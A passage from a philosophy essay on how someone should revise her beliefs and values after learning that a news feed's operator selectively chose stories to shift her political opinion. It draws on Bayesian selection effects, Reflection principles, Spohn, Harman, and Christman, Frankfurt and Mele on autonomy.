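Her principle doesn't specify how much to revise, and it doesn't always specify the direction, because both depend on what the influence did. She allows that people sometimes know too little to correct for it at all.

### True arguments and selected ones

An optimiser can move people using only true statements. Suppose the woman's feed persuaded her with an argument she can fully check, such as a calculation from published budgets showing that the policy costs less than the scheme it replaces. The operator sent it to her because it had worked on other readers. If she checks the figures and finds no mistake, the operator's motive gives her no further reason to doubt the calculation.

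Most arguments about policy are less complete than that, and how much they should persuade someone depends on what the other side could have said. Suppose researchers have published ten evaluations of the policy. Seven will be favourable if it works, and three if it doesn't. The woman starts out thinking both equally likely, then reads three evaluations, all accurately reported and all favourable.

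If someone had drawn the three at random, the chance of getting three favourable ones would be

*(7 × 6 × 5) / (10 × 9 × 8) ≈ 29%*

if the policy works, and

*(3 × 2 × 1) / (10 × 9 × 8) ≈ 0.8%*

if it doesn't. The first is 35 times the second, so her confidence should rise from 50% to about 97%. But an operator who wanted to show her three favourable evaluations could have found them either way. Seeing them therefore tells her nothing about whether the policy works, and her confidence should stay at 50%.

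She can correct this without deciding whether the operator behaved badly. If she picks one of the other seven evaluations at random and it is favourable, she can be certain that the policy works, since a failing policy would have only three favourable evaluations, which she has already seen. If it is unfavourable, her confidence should fall to 30%. Real evidence is never this tidy, but a few items from outside the selection are often more informative than many from inside it.

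White and Vavova need not disagree about this case. White could treat the selection as ordinary evidence about how much the three evaluations show, without giving the cause of a belief any special importance. Vavova could treat it as independent reason to think the woman is overconfident. Their difference matters more when the evidence is sound but the influence may have affected how someone weighed it, as the hidden images did. The data may still seem convincing to that person on rereading. Vavova wouldn't let that settle the matter, while White is more willing to let people rely on their own reasoning.

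When someone learns that an argument was selected to persuade them, it is useful to ask whether it would have reached them if its conclusion had been false. A geography teacher selects lessons that convince her pupils the earth is round, and she can predict that they will believe it. The pupils have no reason to complain, because she wouldn't have taught it if it were false. The feed's operator, by contrast, would have promoted the policy whether or not it worked.

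### When the grounds are gone

This advice assumes that the woman knows which stories persuaded her. After sixty weeks she will have forgotten most of them. In *Change in View* (1986), Gilbert Harman argued that people have limited memories and don't keep track of why they hold most of their beliefs, so they go on believing things long after forgetting their reasons. Someone may be sure that Lisbon is on a river but have no idea where they learned it.

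Harman considered two rules for beliefs whose reasons people have forgotten. He rejected the rule that people should give up a belief whenever they can't associate it with an adequate justification, because they would then have to give up almost everything they know. He instead accepted that they should give up a belief when they positively believe that their reasons for it were no good. Like Vavova, he thought people should revise a belief when they have evidence against their reasons for it, and that merely forgetting those reasons is not enough.

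He drew partly on experiments in which people learned that their evidence was false. In a 1975 study, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard had people try to distinguish real suicide notes from invented ones. They gave the participants made-up scores and later told them that the scores were unrelated to their performance. Participants who had received high scores still rated their own ability higher than those who had received low scores rated theirs. One likely reason is that they had found other support for the belief in the meantime, such as a memory of being good at reading people, and the debriefing didn't remove it.

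The woman may have built up support of this kind as well. She argued for the policy at dinner, thought of her own examples and made friends who agree with her. If she sets aside the feed's stories, she will still have these, and they will seem independent of the feed although she acquired them because of it. Harman's rule clearly applies only if she knows that the feed supplied most of her reasons. If it supplied about half, she may not know which half, and starting again with new evidence would be easier than sorting the old.

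### Trusting one's future opinion

The woman could also have asked in advance how far to trust the opinions that the feed would give her. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle for this, known as Reflection. If *P₀* is a person's probability now and *P₁* is her probability later, then for any claim *A*,

*P₀(A | P₁(A) = x) = x*

The bar means "given that". Suppose a patient is waiting for an X-ray of her wrist. Given that she will be 80% sure tomorrow that it is broken, she should be 80% sure now, because tomorrow she will know everything she knows today and more.

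So her present opinion should be the average of the opinions she might reach, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If she thinks the X-ray is equally likely to leave her 90% or 10% sure of a break, she should now be 50% sure. If she expects it to raise her confidence on average, she should already be more confident.

Suppose the woman's numbers measured her confidence that the policy works. If she knew in week 0 that the feed would take her from 35% to 65%, and trusted it to inform her, she should have moved to 65% immediately. If she was unwilling to, she didn't regard the coming change as learning. If she had known what the operator intended, she could have asked herself before subscribing whether she was willing to make that move.

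Critics pointed out that people can't always trust their future opinions. In 1991 David Christensen imagined someone who has just swallowed a large dose of a drug and is asked how likely it is that she will be able to fly in an hour, supposing that by then she will be 99% sure she can. According to Spohn (2023) in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, Christensen held that the sane answer now is that she almost certainly won't be able to, even supposing she will later be sure she can. Brainwashing, exhaustion and simple forgetting also make future opinions unreliable.

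Van Fraassen (1995) replied to such critics, whose cases mostly resembled that of Ulysses, who knew that the sirens' song would derange him. According to Spohn, he argued that the person who forms opinions ceases to exist in these cases, so the principle has no exceptions. Spohn finds this strange. It also fits gradual influence badly, since nobody could name the week in which the woman stopped being herself. Green and Hitchcock (1994), in *Reflections on reflection*, defend the principle differently. They argue that, properly interpreted, it leaves open whether cases like Christensen's count against it.

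Rachael Briggs offered a correction in 2009 that a person can use when she expects some distortion. In Spohn's statement of it,

*P₀(A | P₁(A) = x) = x − D*

where *D* is how far she expects her later opinion to depart from what true evidence would support. If the feed's stories contain evidence worth 10 points and the selection adds another 20 that the evidence doesn't justify, then *D* is 20 points and a later confidence of 65% is worth 45%. The formula is only as good as the estimate of *D*. The comparison with other readers measures the feed's total effect, 30 points in this case, but doesn't separate the part that good evidence would have produced.

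### Looking back instead of forward

By week 60 the woman needs a principle for the past. Spohn proposes one that reverses Reflection. If a change was for the worse, the later self should defer to the earlier one, so that

*P₁(A | P₀(A) = x) = x*

If someone is muddled today and thinks her dental appointment is on Wednesday, but learns that yesterday she was sure it was on Tuesday, she should believe it is on Tuesday. If her opinion instead changed for the better, she should keep the new one.

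To apply this, the woman must know what she used to think, so she needs her written ratings. If she relied on memory and recalled only a quarter of the change in her opinion, she would defer to an earlier opinion of 57.5% that she never held.

She must also decide whether the change was for the better. Spohn leaves this judgement to the person concerned and assumes that her standards stay the same throughout. This is usually reasonable for drink or forgetting, because a man with a hangover still believes that sober people judge better than drunk ones. But a feed might change the standards too. Suppose it had run stories about how its critics take money from industry and how traditional newspapers ignore ordinary people. By week 60 the woman might rank her sources differently and conclude that she is much better informed. She would then apply the principle correctly and keep the opinion the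 feed gave her.

Many changes also combine gains and losses. Over sixty weeks, the woman learned some true things about the policy and lost sight of the case against it. Deferring to her earlier self would throw away what she learned, but keeping her present view would preserve the distortion. Spohn suggests that in such cases a person can trust only the opinion she would have reached with the new evidence and without the impairment. He has no general method for working out what that opinion would be, and he thinks this problem is closely related to the problem of evidence about one's own errors, which Vavova discusses.

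### Whether a value is one's own

Much of the woman's support for the policy may rest on values rather than beliefs about what is true. It may depend, for example, on how much she cares about fairness compared with low taxes, and no test can show whether she now cares about fairness too much. Spohn thinks that people can always rank two states of belief as better or worse because truth is the only standard that applies. But there are many standards for what kind of person to be, and people often have no settled preference between the ways they might change.

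Philosophers have therefore asked whether a value is the person's own, rather than whether it is correct. This is part of the question of autonomy, or what it is to govern oneself. In 1991 John Christman proposed a historical test. Roughly, people are autonomous with respect to a desire if three conditions hold:

- They didn't resist the process that produced it when they attended to that process, or wouldn't have resisted had they attended to it.
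- Their lack of resistance wasn't due to something that inhibits self-reflection, such as hypnosis or certain drugs.
- Their reflection on the process is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

The test suits hidden influence because it depends on what people would have done if they had looked at how they were being influenced. The feed seems to fail because the woman would probably have cancelled her subscription if she had known in week 0 that an operator was choosing stories to make her support the policy. She would probably not have resisted a friend who set out both sides over several evenings, even if she had ended up with the same values.

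However, the process may have changed her willingness to resist it. By week 60 she might say, after careful thought, that she wouldn't have minded the selection, because it drew her attention to something important. Christman's second condition deals with influences that stop people from reflecting, but she may reflect as carefully as ever with her changed values.

Asking the woman as she was in week 0 would avoid this, but it would again give the earlier self a veto. Many people would have resisted something they now value. An alcoholic may fight every stage of his treatment and later be glad that his family insisted. It would be odd to tell him that his wish to stay sober is not his own. Asking the woman each week, as she is that week, does not help either. She might accept every step, like the man turning the dial, because a change of half a point is too small to object to.

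In a later version of his view, Christman asked whether people would feel alienated from a value if they reflected on how they came to have it. Someone who learns that her love of a brand came from a campaign aimed at lonely children may be disgusted by it from then on. This test avoids the veto, since the alcoholic can look back at his treatment without feeling alienated. But the process has again changed the person who is reflecting, and a thorough optimiser would make sure that she didn't feel alienated from the result.

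### Whether present endorsement is enough

On the rival view, the history of a value doesn't matter. In 1971 Harry Frankfurt distinguished ordinary desires from desires about which desires to have. A smoker may want a cigarette but wish he didn't, in which case the craving moves him against his will. Another person may want to help strangers and be glad of it. Frankfurt argued that what matters is whether people identify with the desires they act on, and he later added that how they came to do so makes no difference. On this view, if the woman cares about fairness and is glad that she does, the value is hers, whatever the feed did.

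The best argument for this position is that nobody chose their first values. Parents, schools and neighbours shaped them before the person could resist or consent. If an unchosen origin meant that a value wasn't one's own, people would have no values of their own to judge the others by. Anyone who judges values by their history therefore has to explain why a feed's influence is worse than a parent's. Pointing to the feed's purpose isn't enough, because parents also try to shape their children.

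Alfred Mele gave the best-known counterexample to the view that present endorsement is enough for autonomy in 1995. Ann is a philosopher who has chosen over the years to make work the centre of her life. Her colleague Beth is equally gifted but cares more about other things. Their dean wants more from Beth, so he has brainwashers secretly study Ann and give Beth the same values overnight. Beth wakes up eager to work and, on reflection, wholeheartedly endorses her new devotion. If present endorsement is enough, Beth is as autonomous as Ann, which most people find hard to accept.

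Frankfurt accepted this sort of conclusion. He held that if a manipulator gives someone a whole new character, that person may be responsible for living by it, just as people are for the characters that ordinary causes gave them. This reply is more convincing when the person has lived with the new values for years, tested them against experience and kept them. On the first morning, Beth has done none of this, and her only basis for valuing work so highly is the brainwashing.

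That suggests a compromise in which a person's endorsement of their values counts for more if it has survived a test it could have failed. The woman could give up the feed for some months, spend time with thoughtful opponents of the policy, read the operator's document and then ask again what she cares about. If she still endorses her new values, she has better grounds for keeping them than if she had only introspected in week 60. This doesn't solve Mele's problem, because a sufficiently thorough brainwasher could make Beth's values survive any such test, but the feed's influence was much weaker than that.

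### Suspend judgement, re-examine, go back or keep the view

If the woman has good reason to think that the feed distorted her view but can't tell how far, Vavova's principle supports suspending judgement, at least about the facts. This does little harm when nothing depends on the answer. It is harder before a referendum, where abstaining also affects the result. An optimiser may even be used to make people give up. A company that hopes to block a safety rule can gain as much if the public decides that nobody knows as it would if the public opposed the rule.

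Re-examining the grounds for her belief is usually better when she can get evidence that wasn't chosen by the operator. Harman's account implies that she doesn't need to remember what persuaded her before she does this. Because her standards may have shifted too, she should decide what evidence would change her mind before she looks at any, and ask somebody with no stake in the policy to pick the sources.

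Spohn's backward principle implies going back to the baseline when a change was simply for the worse. But her baseline of 35 may not be the right target. If similar readers without the selection had risen by 12 points because of events in the news, 47 would be a better estimate of where she would be now without it, though this relies on a group average and her own figure could be well above or below it. Going back would also mean losing anything true that she had learned from the feed. For values, Christman's test gives a weaker reason to go back than it may seem. A value that fails the test is not her own, but it may still be a good one, and she could adopt it again knowing how she first came to hold it.

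She can reasonably keep the new view if she has no independent sign that it is wrong, or if she has checked the arguments and they hold up. Frankfurt would let her keep her new values as long as she endorses them. Even then, she would be wise to put off anything she can't undo, such as a large donation or a break with her brother, until she has been away from the feed for a while.

When a person learns that her feed has shifted a view that mixes facts and values, as most political opinions do, the most defensible course is to treat the two differently. She should move her factual beliefs towards what she would probably have thought without the feed's selection, then look for evidence elsewhere. Meanwhile, she can hold her new values provisionally, since neither her old self nor her new one has a better claim to judge them.

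She should also consider who is telling her that she was moved. Opponents of the policy have an interest in persuading its supporters that someone manipulated them, and the claim is easy to make about anyone who has changed sides. Partisan warnings about ChatGPT made people less willing to accept what most economists believe. And if her original opposition came from the newspaper her father read, and its editor chose stories to turn readers against such policies, she has as much reason to re-examine her 35 as her 65.
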